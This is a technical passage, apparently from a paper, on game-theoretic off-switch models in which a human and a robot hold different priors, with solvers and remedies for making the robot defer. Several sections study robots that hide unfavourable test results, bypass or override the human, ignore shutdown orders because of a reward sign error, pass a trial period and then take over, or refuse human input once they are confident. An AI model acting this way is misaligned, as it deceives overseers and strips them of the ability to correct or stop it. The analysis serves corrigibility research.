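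The equal division of off-path beliefs does need replacing. In the earlier example, H's prior is 0.08 for (1.0, legacy), 0.32 for (1.0, modern) and 0.30 for each of the version 2.0 combinations. If R never waits, PBE-CFR gives H a belief of 0.5 in legacy code on both versions. This would require R to be four times as likely to wait by mistake on legacy code as on modern code under version 1.0, but equally likely under version 2.0. R can't see the version, so no single pattern of mistakes fits both, and the beliefs fail the definition of a two-prior PBE. The program should store a relative probability of mistakes for each of R's observations and combine it with H's prior.

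Different priors also remove the convergence guarantee for zero-sum games. The proof requires the players' expected payoffs to be opposed, but with different priors both players can expect to win even when the payoffs add up to zero in every state, as in the bet between H and R over the version and the code.

### A public belief for repeated play

If R asks for permission many times, the history that each player might react to grows with every round. Beliefs and strategies also depend on each other, so the modeller can't simply solve the rounds one at a time from the end. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, summarise the history in a *public belief*, which is what an outsider who saw only the public events would believe about the players' private information. Each player's move then depends on that belief and on the player's current private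 information.

Suppose a player has private information $x$ and the strategy gives move $a$ the probability $\lambda(a \mid x)$. If $x$ doesn't change, the public belief $\pi$ about it changes after the move to

$$\pi'(x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,\lambda(a \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\lambda(a \mid x')}.$$

The program starts with the last round, which it solves as a separate game for every possible public belief, recording the game's value to each player. It then solves each earlier round in turn, adding to each player's payoff the value recorded for the next round at the updated belief. Within a round, the strategies and the updating rule must be consistent with each other, so the program has to find them together, but it can solve one round at a time. Ouyang and colleagues prove that any solution of this recursion is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

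Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, handle play with no fixed end by replacing the backward recursion with a single equation for a rule that stays the same in every round. When the denominator in the formula is zero, they treat the unexpected move as uninformative. In the File Deletion Game, this means assuming that R is equally likely to wait by mistake on either kind of code. If H's prior for legacy code is 0.5, she would then allow only version 2.0 after an unexpected wait, and the equilibrium in which R always acts disappears.

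The recursion may have no solution. Ouyang and colleagues conjecture that one always exists, but they prove this only for a class of games in which, among other conditions, a player's private information doesn't affect that player's own payoff. Shutdown games fall outside this class because R's knowledge of the code affects its payoff. The usual existence proofs need payoffs that change smoothly, but values in the recursion can jump. In Ouyang and colleagues' example, two transmitters share a channel, and a message gets through only if one of them sends alone. Suppose the public probability that the second has a message is 0.5. If the probability for the first is just below 2/3, both send in the last round, and the first expects a payoff of 0 when it has a message. At 2/3, the second stays silent and the first expects 1.

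The method also misses equilibria in which the players react to events that carry no information. For instance, H might refuse R's next ten requests as punishment for bypassing her. If the bypass revealed nothing about R's private information, the public belief wouldn't reflect it.

With two priors, the outsider needs two public beliefs, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$, one calculated from each prior, and each player's values have to be calculated from that player's own belief. Both players can calculate both beliefs because the priors are common knowledge. The proof that a solution is an equilibrium should still hold, since it compares one player's options at a time under that player's beliefs.

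Tracking two beliefs can take a lot of computation. A program that uses 101 grid points for each probability has to solve 10,201 small games per round if it tracks the two separately. Often the program can store only H's belief and calculate R's from it with Alonso and Câmara's formula. This works if the disputed facts stay fixed and the players agree on how likely every public event is in each state. If the facts change between rounds, it may no longer be possible to calculate one current belief from the other, and the program then has to track both.

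| Method | Common prior | Two priors |
|---|---|---|
| Listing pure strategies (common payoff) | always finds an equilibrium | may find none |
| Taking turns to switch to a best reply (common payoff) | always stops | may go round in circles |
| PBE-CFR, zero-sum payoffs | convergence theorem | no guarantee |
| PBE-CFR, common payoff | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Public-belief recursion | solutions are equilibria, but may not exist | the same, if the program uses both beliefs |

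### A solver for one round

In a one-round game, the two tables $d_H$ and $d_R$ contain everything a solver needs, so only the line that computes them needs to use the priors. The following program applies regret minimisation to these tables. The weights $k(o_R)$ are the relative probabilities of a mistaken wait after each of R's observations, and $e$ is a small number such as 0.001.

```
Input: P_H, P_R, P(o_H, o_R | s), u_a, u_o, k, e, rounds T

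1. Compute d_H from P_H and d_R from P_R.
2. Give all of a player's moves equal probability.
3. Repeat T times:
   a. For each o_R, value R's moves:
        switch off = 0
        act  = sum over o_H of d_R(o_H, o_R)
        wait = sum over o_H of d_R(o_H, o_R) * Prob(ON at o_H)
   b. For each o_H, value H's moves:
        OFF = 0
        ON  = sum over o_R of
              d_H(o_H, o_R) * (Prob(wait at o_R) + e * k(o_R))
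   c. Add to each move's regret: its value minus the
      value of the player's current strategy.
   d. Set new probabilities in proportion to positive
      regrets (equal if no regret is positive).
4. Average the strategies over all rounds.
5. Set negligible probabilities to 0 and rescale the rest.
6. Verify the result. If it fails, change the starting
   probabilities, e or T, and run again.
```

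Step 3b doesn't divide by the probability of a wait, so rounds in which R waits more often get more weight, as in ordinary CFR. This avoids the problem with averaged beliefs. The term with $e$ keeps H learning when R has stopped waiting. She may still learn slowly if R waited often in the early rounds and hardly ever later, so $T$ should be many times larger than $1/e$.

The program is not guaranteed to converge. If it doesn't, and one player has few observations, the modeller can list strategies instead, including those in which a player randomises.

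### Verifying the output

A candidate equilibrium is much easier to check than to find. This checklist applies to any solver for the one-round game:

1. Check that each prior adds up to 1 and that both give positive probability to the same states.
2. Compute $d_R$ a second time, using H's prior and multiplying the payoffs in each state by $P_R(s)/P_H(s)$. The two tables should be identical.
3. For each of R's observations, compare all three moves under R's beliefs. No move should beat one that R uses by more than the chosen tolerance.
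4. For each of H's observations that she can reach, compute her belief after a wait from her own prior and compare ON with OFF. Divide by the probability of the wait, or a serious mistake after a rare wait will look negligible.
5. If R never waits, look for one set of mistake weights that makes H's planned answer best at all her observations. This means solving a set of linear inequalities. (If some combinations of observations are impossible, H may have unreached information sets even when R sometimes waits, and these need the same check.)
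6. Run the solver on games with known answers. The File Deletion Game with an even prior has an optimal pair worth 7/4, although the solver may also find poorer equilibria. In the label game, R must wait on A with probability 17/28, and H must allow version 1 with probability 7/17.
7. Repeat the run from many starting points, including ones that favour each convention, and record every equilibrium with its value under both priors.

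## Whether evidence, messages and repeated play remove the disagreement

So far, both priors have stayed fixed while H and R chose their strategies. If the players could settle their disagreement before R moves, they would be playing a game with a common prior. They could try to settle it by examining evidence together, exchanging messages, or playing many rounds and watching the results.

### Evidence that both players see

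Suppose H and R watch the same test and agree on how often it gives each result in each state. If a player's probability of the good state is $p$ before the result and $p'$ after it, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is the same for both players. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the result adds the same amount to both players' log-odds, and the gap between them stays at

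$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

Equivalently, the ratio of R's odds to H's odds never changes. The table starts from $h = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$ and uses a public test that is right 80% of the time, so each good result multiplies both players' odds by 4.

| Good results in a row | H's probability | R's probability | Difference | R's odds ÷ H's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 9 |
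| 1 | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.173 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.993 | 0.052 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.014 | 9 |

Even when H and R are both nearly certain of the good state, the fixed ratio between their odds still matters if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose an action gains 1 in the good state and loses 10,000 in the bad one, so it is worth taking only if the odds of the good state exceed 10,000 to 1. If H's odds are 1,000 to 1 and R's are 21,000 to 1, their probabilities are 0.9990 and 0.99995. H expects to lose about 9 from the action, while R expects to gain about 0.5.

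### When shared evidence makes R willing to wait

In the example with the 80% signal, both priors must lie between 0.2 and 0.8 (odds between 1/4 and 4) for R to strictly prefer waiting for a human who uses her signal. Suppose that public evidence with likelihood ratio $m$ arrives before H reads her private signal and is independent of that signal given the state. This evidence multiplies both players' odds by $m$. Some value of $m$ brings both players' odds between 1/4 and 4 if and only if the larger odds are less than 4 ÷ 1/4 = 16 times the smaller.

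With $r = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$, the ratio is 9 and any $m$ between 1/4 and 4/9 works, so the evidence has to count against the action by a moderate amount. For instance, a bad result from a public test that is right 75% of the time divides both odds by 3, which moves R to 0.75 and H to 0.25, and R now waits. A good result would have moved R to 0.96, and R would have kept bypassing H.

With $r = 0.7$ and $h = 0.1$, the odds are 7/3 and 1/9. Their ratio is 21, so no shared evidence can bring both players into the range.

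| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | H's answer to a wait | R's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| below 3/7 | always stops | switch off or wait |
| 3/7 to 9/4 | always stops | act |
| 9/4 to 36 | follows her signal | act |
| above 36 | always allows | act or wait |

Strong evidence in either direction makes H and R agree on what to do. But R is then at best indifferent about waiting, because H would give the same answer whatever signal she received.

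If H's signal is right with probability $x$ instead of 0.8, the range runs from $1-x$ to $x$. The odds at its two ends are $(1-x)/x$ and $x/(1-x)$, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{\text{larger odds}}{\text{smaller odds}} < \left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^2.$$

The limit is 2.25 for a signal that is 60% accurate, 16 at 80%, 81 at 90% and 361 at 95%. A ratio of 21 requires an accuracy above about 82%. At 83%, the public evidence would need a likelihood ratio between 1.84 and 2.09. At 90%, the range widens to between 1 and 3.86. Improving H's signal can therefore make R willing to wait where more public evidence alone could not.

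### Whether opinions merge in the long run

In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved that if two people with different priors agree about which events are possible and watch the same endless stream of data, each is certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves this by following the ratio between the probabilities that the two priors gave to the data so far. Once this ratio settles at a positive number, both people must find each new piece of data about equally likely, so their forecasts match. In the example with $h = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, the ratio settles at 0.5/0.9 if the state is good.

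Beliefs can merge slowly. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, though neither is sure. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 1 percentage point. But the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event in the whole sequence of future flips is still 23 percentage points, down from 99.

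The condition about possible events also matters. If R is certain that the chance of heads is exactly 0.6 and H is certain that it is exactly 0.4, no finite run of flips contradicts either of them, and their forecasts never change.

Two people whose forecasts of the data merge may still disagree about the state, because they may be unsure what the data mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, the published version of their 2006 paper, show that a tiny amount of such doubt can be enough to prevent agreement. Suppose H and R watch a scanner that reads "good" or "bad" many times. H's prior for the good state is 1/3, and R's is 2/3. H thinks the scanner is right almost exactly 80% of the time, and R thinks almost exactly 81%. Each also sees a 1% chance that its accuracy is something else entirely, in which case the readings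 may be uninformative.

If 80% of the readings are "good" in the long run, H becomes almost certain that the state is good. R considers 80% nearly impossible for a working scanner, so it concludes that the readings are uninformative and returns to its prior of 2/3. If the frequency is 81%, R becomes almost certain that the state is good and H returns to the prior of 1/3. Although both see the same readings, at least one of them learns nothing about the state. Before the readings, each was nearly sure that only they would learn the true state.

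It takes thousands of readings to tell 80% from 81%, and until then the two players' beliefs draw closer together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this period of agreement can last as long as we like if the doubt about accuracy is small enough. Whether agreement lasts forever depends on how quickly the probabilities each player assigns fall as accuracy moves away from the expected value. Agreement is fragile if they fall slowly, like a power law, and robust if they fall as fast as in a normal distribution. A shutdown decision based on a few dozen shared tests is unlikely to run into this long-run disagreement, but one based on the logs of a large fleet of robots might.

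### What each player expects evidence to do

A single test result can widen the gap between H's and R's probabilities. If H starts at 0.5 and R at 0.1, a good result from a test that is right 80% of the time moves them to 0.80 and 0.31, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.49. But neither expects the gap to widen on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that each party expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. This always holds with two states, but with more it requires conditions on how the priors and the evidence are ordered.

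With $h = 0.5$, $r = 0.9$ and a test that is 80% accurate, R gives a good result a probability of 0.74, so it expects H's belief to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64. H thinks both results are equally likely, so H expects R's belief to fall from 0.9 to an average of 0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.692 = 0.83.

This gives both players a reason to produce evidence for each other. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies this incentive in a model of an adviser and a decision maker. Both want the decision $a$ to match an unknown quantity $\omega$, and each loses $(a-\omega)^2$. Their priors for $\omega$ have different means, 0 for the decision maker and $\mu$ for the adviser. The adviser works to obtain a noisy measurement of $\omega$, which it can show or withhold but not falsify. The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

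Let $\mu = 2$, and let the priors and the measurement error each have variance 1. After seeing a measurement $s$, the decision maker chooses $s/2$, while the adviser would like $s/2 + 1$. The adviser therefore hides measurements that would lower the decision too much. If the adviser gets a measurement half the time, Che and Kartik's equations imply that it hides every measurement between about −4.39 and −0.39. The decision maker knows this, so when the adviser reports nothing, she chooses −0.19 instead of 0. Che and Kartik call this the *prejudicial effect*, and an adviser who has no measurement suffers from it too.

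### A robot that hides bad results

The same thing can happen with an off switch. Suppose R can't bypass H, who has no signal of her own. The action again pays +1 or −1, and the prior probability of +1 is 0.9 for R and 0.55 for H. Half the time, R has the result of a test that is 80% accurate. R can show or hide this result, but it can't prove that it has no result. R shows every good result, and H then allows the action. A bad result would lower H's probability to 0.23, so she would stop the action, but it would lower R's only to 0.69, so R would still want to go ahead.

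If H took silence to mean that R had no result, she would stay at 0.55 and allow the action, and R would then hide every bad result. But in that case silence multiplies her odds by

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.2}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.8} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which takes her to 0.45, so she should stop the action. As long as R shows its good results, the only equilibrium answer to silence is OFF. Compared with an R that hid nothing, this costs 0.05 by H's prior and 0.40 by R's. Both would gain if R could commit itself to showing every result.

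Different priors can also help H. In the numerical version of Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who shares the decision maker's prior gains 0.5 from obtaining a measurement that both will see. The adviser with $\mu = 2$ gains 3.5, because it also expects the measurement to correct what it sees as her mistake, so it works harder to obtain one. Che and Kartik find that the decision maker does best with an adviser whose opinion differs from hers at least slightly. An adviser that makes the decision itself has nobody to persuade and loses this extra motive, much as a robot that can bypass H would.

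R may also be able to choose which test to run. In Alonso and Câmara's example of a politician and a bureaucrat, the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects from the project. Before any test, the bureaucrat expects 1.7 and the politician expects 1.1. The politician therefore expects a test that reveals the benefit exactly to lower effort to 1.1 on average. Alonso and Câmara show that the politician should instead test only whether the benefit is 1.5. Effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it isn't. The politician thinks the rise has a probability of 0.9 and so expects an average effort of 1.8, while the bureaucrat gives it a probability of 0.6 and expects 1.7.

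A loyal R has less reason to be selective. If a free test reveals the state completely, R wants H to see the result whatever their priors, because she will then choose as R would. If the test is imperfect, R may prefer her to know less. In the earlier example where H had an alarm, adding the 80% signal made waiting worth less to R, so an R that controlled the signal would withhold it.

### A human who ignores what a request reveals

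Even players with the same prior can fail to communicate. In Tong's warehouse game, a grasp is worth 430 on a sound shelf and −840 on a failing one. The operator and the robot share a prior of 0.30 for a collapse, but only the robot has inspected the shelf. The robot can act or ask for oversight, and asking carries a penalty of 100. It doesn't know whether the operator would lose from a collapse, and gives this a probability of 0.5.

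Suppose the shelf is about to collapse and the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence. Her belief stays at 0.30, below her threshold of about 0.34, so she lets the grasp go ahead. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't spend 100 on a request that would change nothing. It grabs the item, at an expected loss of 840.

Now suppose both know that the robot asks only when the shelf is about to collapse. A request then raises her probability of a collapse to 1, and she stops the robot. If the robot gives probability $b$ to her being an operator who would lose from a collapse, asking is worthwhile when $840b > 100$, or $b$ is above about 0.12. With $b = 0.5$, this arrangement gains

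$$0.30 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$$

on average over always acting.

Tong calls the region between the two outcomes a "slab" of avoidable harm. It covers every case in which $b$ is above 0.12 and the prior probability of a collapse is at most 0.34. In these cases the robot knows of the danger and stopping would help, but the grasp goes ahead. Since the players share a prior, the cause is the operator's failure to learn from the request. The threshold of 0.12 doesn't depend on the probability of a collapse. A request that reveals the danger makes the operator's prior irrelevant, just as H's prior stops mattering when a wait reveals the type of code. So if requests had a clear meaning, they would protect the operator even if she and the robot started from different priors.

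### How long the lesson takes

If the same robot keeps proposing the same grasp, the operator can learn from the results. Let $L$ be the distance in log-odds from her prior to the 0.34 threshold, $\eta$ the average amount by which one grasp raises her log-odds of danger when the danger is real, and $M$ the largest possible rise from one grasp. Tong proves that the expected number of grasps before she starts to step in lies between

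$$\frac{L}{\eta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{L+M}{\eta}.$$

Her log-odds have to climb by $L$ at an average rate of $\eta$, and the last step can overshoot by at most $M$.

The bounds don't apply to the warehouse, because a sound shelf never produces a toppled stack or a dropped item. On a failing shelf one of these happens in 90% of grasps, and a single one proves that the shelf is failing. Suppose that accidents happen in 20% of grasps if the robot's method is dangerous and in 10% if it is safe, and keep the threshold at 0.34. Then $\eta = 0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln(8/9) \approx 0.044$ and $M = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the method is dangerous, an operator who starts at 0.30 needs between 4 and 20 grasps on average to reach the threshold. One who starts at 0.05 needs between 51 and 67, and the robot uses the dangerous method for all of them.

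The robot can shorten this by asking, even though the operator will ignore the first request. In Tong's version, the operator takes a request into account from the next round onwards. The robot loses 100 and the first grasp still goes ahead, but the operator stops the later ones. If a payoff one round later counts for $\gamma$ times as much as one now, asking every time beats always acting when $b$ is above $0.12/\gamma$, or about 0.13 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Tong doesn't show that asking every time is optimal, and leaves the best policy over many rounds as an open problem.

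Nobody observes how a stopped grasp would have turned out, which suggests that repeated play corrects some mistaken priors and preserves others. Suppose shelves collapse 10% of the time, but an operator puts the chance at 40% and the robot leaves every decision to her without inspecting anything. She expects 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 840 = −78 from a grasp, so she always refuses. Each refusal forgoes 303 on average, and she never sees a grasp that could change her mind. An operator who was too optimistic would allow grasps and see the accidents. A robot that is too pessimistic and always switches itself off also never sees the outcomes that could correct its prior.

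### The learning objection

In an equilibrium with different priors, the players know each other's strategies but disagree about how often the states occur. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, argue that this combination is hard to justify as the result of experience. Players who had watched enough rounds to learn each other's strategies would usually have learned the frequencies of the states too, and so would agree about them.

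In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is best given its beliefs about the state and the other player's strategy, and whatever the player observes occurs as often as it expects. Its beliefs about things it never observes can be wrong.

For example, when H has the 80% signal, with $r = 0.75$ and $h = 0.25$, R waits and H follows her signal. R expects her to play ON in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of rounds, while she expects to do so in 35%. If chance draws a new state each round, they can't both be right, and they will find this out by counting her answers, even if they never see an outcome. They may keep playing the same strategies, but they can't both keep their priors and have correct beliefs about her strategy.

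Learning the frequencies can remove the disagreement about the state without leading R to defer. Suppose R starts at 0.9, always acts, and learns from the outcomes that the state is good 60% of the time. Waiting for an H who follows her signal would be worth 0.40, against 0.20 for acting. But R has never waited, so it has never seen how she answers. If it wrongly believes that she would always refuse, it will keep acting and never observe anything that corrects this belief.

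Different priors can survive when players see each other's actions but not the results. Dekel and colleagues give the example of jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. After many trials, the jurors may know how the others vote, but they never learn which defendants were guilty. Shutdown decisions are similar when the harm from an action stays hidden, as with a security flaw that nobody discovers.

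Dekel and colleagues also raise a consistency problem. Suppose we replace chance with a player who is indifferent between all its moves and makes them with the same probabilities as chance. In equilibrium everyone must know that player's strategy, so the human and the robot can't hold different priors. The definition of a two-prior PBE avoids this only by treating chance differently from the players.

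The objection is weaker when the players face a decision only once, because they have no earlier rounds to learn from and have to work out each other's strategies by reasoning. Dekel and colleagues expressly set that kind of reasoning aside. Che and Kartik concede that learning is harder to invoke when priors differ, but reply that many of their results need only repeated elimination of bad strategies if the adviser's measurement is public. The 80% signal game works the same way, because H's best answer doesn't depend on what R does. In the File Deletion Game, the players would still have to agree on a convention.

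Inspection is another way to learn a robot's strategy without learning the frequencies. H could run R's program on a hundred simulated cases of legacy code and a hundred of modern code and see when it waits. She would learn nothing about how common each kind is, because she chose the numbers herself. R can't run H in the same way, but its designers could give it a log of her past answers, sorted by what she had seen, with equal numbers of good and bad readings.

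## Checking the result and making deference hold

Even after a modeller has solved a two-prior game, the real robot may behave differently from the solution. R may have misjudged H, H may not reason as the equilibrium requires, or R may have the wrong goal. These faults can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs.

### When R is wrong about H's prior

The example with the 80% signal assumed that both priors are common knowledge. Suppose instead that R's prior is 0.7 and it wrongly believes H's prior is 0.1. R expects her to refuse whatever her signal, so it acts, for an expected payoff of 0.40 under its own prior. If H's prior is 0.5, she would have followed her signal, and waiting would have given 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.50 under R's prior. The mistake lowers the expected payoff by 0.10 under R's prior and by 0.30 under H's.

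R can also wait when it shouldn't. With a prior of 0.3, R expects a payoff of 0.10 from waiting if it believes H follows her signal. But if H's prior is actually 0.9, she allows the action whatever her signal, and waiting is worth 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.40, which is less than R would get by switching itself off.

If R is unsure about H, let $g$ be its probability that she follows her signal, and suppose that otherwise she always refuses. Waiting is then worth $g(r - 0.2)$, which beats acting when

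$$g > \frac{2r-1}{r-0.2}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for an R at 0.6, 0.8 for an R at 0.7 and about 0.91 for an R at 0.75.

H can't settle the question by announcing her prior. With R at 0.7, an H at 0.1 expects −0.80 if R acts and 0 if it waits, so she also wants R to think she is at 0.5. Since both kinds of H would make the same announcement, R should learn nothing from it. Her past answers are better evidence, because an H at 0.1 never allows the action, even after a good reading. She could approve one action to mislead R, but she would expect to lose 0.38 on it. A robot that always acts would need its designers to supply a log of her past answers.

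### When H doesn't interpret the wait

Garber and colleagues call a human "unaware" if she decides from her own observation and ignores that R waited. She corresponds to level 1 in level-k reasoning, where a level-0 player moves at random and a level-k player gives the best reply to opponents at lower levels.

In the File Deletion Game, suppose both players assign probability 0.4 to version 1.0 and 0.7 to legacy code. Under the wait-on-modern policy, R runs legacy code at once and waits on modern code. R expects H to allow the code only on version 2.0, which makes waiting worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. But an unaware H still assigns probability 0.7 to legacy code, so she allows the code on both versions. Modern code then crashes every 1.0 machine, which reduces the value of waiting to 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 and the expected payoff of the whole game from 1.32 to 0.72.

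At a prior of 0.5 for legacy code, an unaware H gives the same answers as one who understands the wait, so the problem wouldn't show up in ordinary logs. A tester needs a case where H's prior alone would lead her to a different answer than the meaning of the wait would. With a prior of 0.7, for instance, the tester can check whether she stops the code on version 1.0.

One more level of reasoning doesn't help. A level-1 R thinks that H answers at random, which makes waiting worth half as much as acting, so R always acts. A level-2 H who sees a wait therefore concludes that it came from a level-0 R, which waits equally often on both kinds of code, so she learns nothing about the code either. Most people in the experiments that Garber and colleagues cite stop at these levels, so designers should tell H what a wait means.

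### Mistakes about H's goals and reasoning

R may also refuse to wait because it thinks H reasons badly. In Wängberg and colleagues' model, H knows whether the action is good but gives the wrong answer with some probability. If that probability is 0.2 and the payoffs are +1 and −1, waiting is worth $r - 0.2$, the same as for a rational H who follows an 80% signal. R makes the same choice in both cases, but better evidence would help only the rational H. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can show H the true state and see whether her mistakes stop.

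A wrong goal is more dangerous than either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a robot that tries to learn what H values from her instructions. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and H knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes R count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action in both states, so it ignores H's advice and any order to shut down. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no case is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever H does.

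Carey remarks that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble, but in this game it would have to be extremely wrong. Suppose R has the right payoffs and thinks that H picks her instruction at random 1% of the time. An instruction to play safe is then 0.995/0.005 = 199 times as likely when the risky action is bad as when it is good. R prefers the risky action only if the odds that it is bad are below 1 to 51, so R would override H only if its prior odds that the action is bad were below about 1 to 10,000 (199 × 51). The sign error has its effect at any prior, even if R knows the state.

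Carey also describes how a faulty robot could pass a test of its model of H. In a proposal by Milli and colleagues, R obeys for a trial period and takes over only if it has predicted H's choices accurately. Suppose R treats a good action and a bad one as a single action, which it always carries out in the bad way. It predicts H perfectly, takes over, and does harm from then on.

Sometimes a wrong prior about goals matters only because of how R interprets H. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have H and R finish a block structure, each placing one block, with H going first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Only H knows which shape she wants. A literal-minded R assumes that she builds as if she were alone, so it expects a side placement with probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B.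 If its prior for A is $b$, a side placement raises this to

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is still below one half if $b$ is below 1/3. H then has no move that would get her shape A.

If R expects H to choose her placement as a hint, it reads "side" as A and "top" as B, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible from any prior. But this depends on H giving hints. If she wants B and starts at the side half the time without meaning anything by it, R builds the wrong shape half the time.

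*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, also lists a less rational human and an inaccurate prior as separate reasons why such a robot may ignore instructions. It identifies the inaccurate prior as the one that undermines H's ability to correct important errors.

### When R has nothing left to learn

An uncertain robot has a reason to wait for H's answer only while it expects the answer to be informative. The *problem of fully updated deference*, named on the AI safety site Arbital, is that R loses this reason once it has learned everything it expects to learn from her. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and thinks human oversight can correct neither the goal nor its errors in pursuing it. For such an agent, a human veto is only a risk. Clark accepts that an agent with real uncertainty about its goal would still prefer to defer if it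 is well calibrated and the human is rational.

The same thing can happen with facts about the world. Suppose R has already seen H's signal. If they share a prior, R would make the same choice as H, so it gains nothing by waiting and would decide alone if asking had even the slightest downside. If R's prior is 0.9 and H's is 0.5, R would decide alone after a bad signal even if asking had no downside, because it would still rather act than let H refuse.

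R's own evidence can also remove its reason to wait. Suppose R starts with a belief of 0.5, receives good readings from an independent 80% test, and faces an H who follows her signal. At first, waiting is worth 0.30 more than acting. After one good reading, R's belief rises to 0.80 and the two options are worth the same. After a second, it rises to 0.94 and acting is better by 0.14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in the original game, where R's incentive to keep its off switch falls as the action's expected payoff moves away from zero.

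A robot asks H less often as it learns, while one with an unusual prior may bypass her from the start. A tester can tell the two apart more directly by showing H everything R has observed and checking whether she still disagrees with R.

### When R doubts its own updating

Good's theorem on the value of free information assumes that the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that a machine could be certain of this. Both exact and approximate updating are NP-hard in general. A capable machine would also know that its hardware and software can fail. Any positive probability of failure makes refusing free information the best choice in some decision.

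To see how, suppose H reports her 80% signal and R makes the final decision. With R at 0.7, following the report is worth 0.50. If R misprocesses it and does the opposite, it acts only after bad readings, which is worth 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.10. If this happens with probability $\delta$, listening is worth

$$0.50(1-\delta) - 0.10\delta = 0.50 - 0.60\delta,$$

which is less than the 0.40 from acting at once if $\delta$ is above 1/6. For an R at 0.79, the limit is only 1/60.

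This can't happen if H's answer takes effect automatically, because R then has nothing to decide after she gives it. Neth points out that the design determines which problem arises. An R that must carry out her answer may avoid asking because the answer could be wrong, and an R that decides for itself may avoid asking because it distrusts its own use of the answer. An R that merely has a different prior would be happy to hear her reading, so a refusal to listen suggests doubt about updating. (Neth adds that robots designed to be averse to risk or ambiguity can also have reasons to avoid information.)

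### Better information for H

If the disagreement is about the state of the world, improving H's signal has the advantage that neither player has to give up a prior or commit to anything. With R's prior at 0.9 and H's at 0.5, R waits once the signal is more than 90% accurate. At 95% accuracy, R expects a payoff of 0.85 from waiting and 0.80 from acting, and H's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.45.

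Partial improvements in the signal's accuracy may achieve nothing. Raising it from 60% to 89% leaves H's payoff at 0, because R still acts. Just past 90%, her payoff jumps to 0.40. A safety team with a limited budget could spend all of it before reaching that point, and for other pairs of priors a moderately good signal can even make an R that used to wait stop waiting. Giving both players more shared evidence does not replace a more accurate signal, since it leaves the gap between their log-odds unchanged.

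### Giving R the human's prior

Designers could instead replace R's prior with H's. In the example, this lowers R's prior from 0.9 to 0.5, so R waits. As before, waiting is the better choice only if the true frequency of good states is below 0.8, so the change can still help when H's prior is quite inaccurate. If H is right and the frequency is 0.5, the change gains 0.30 per decision. If R was right and the frequency is 0.9, it loses 0.10.

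Adopting H's prior also removes her motive to misreport it. If R adopts whatever prior she announces and the two then play an optimal pair of strategies for that prior, reporting her true prior gives her the highest expected payoff possible under it.

The remedy has two weaknesses besides the risk that H is wrong. If R's prior came from training on real data, replacing it discards that evidence. The remedy also doesn't guarantee that R will wait, because R may still have private information. In the original File Deletion Game, R and H share a prior, but R still runs legacy code without asking.

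### Agreeing on an averaged prior

The players could also compromise by choosing the strategies that maximise a weighted sum of their expected payoffs, with weight $w$ on R's and $1-w$ on H's. For any pair of strategies $\sigma$, let $u_\sigma(s)$ be the average payoff in state $s$. Both players calculate the same $u_\sigma(s)$, because they agree about payoffs and about how likely each observation is in each state. The weighted sum is therefore

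$$w\sum_s P_R(s)\,u_\sigma(s) + (1-w)\sum_s P_H(s)\,u_\sigma(s) = \sum_s \big[wP_R(s) + (1-w)P_H(s)\big]\,u_\sigma(s).$$

The right-hand side is the expected payoff under a single prior, the weighted average of the two priors. So the compromise is an ordinary common-prior problem, and the results that Garber and colleagues proved for optimal pairs apply to it again.

With equal weights, R's prior of 0.9 and H's prior of 0.5 average to 0.7. At 0.7, R expects 0.50 from waiting for an H who follows her signal and 0.40 from acting, so R waits. The 0.50 is the average of the value of waiting under R's prior, 0.70, and under H's, 0.30. R would wait whenever the weight $w$ on its own prior is below 0.75.

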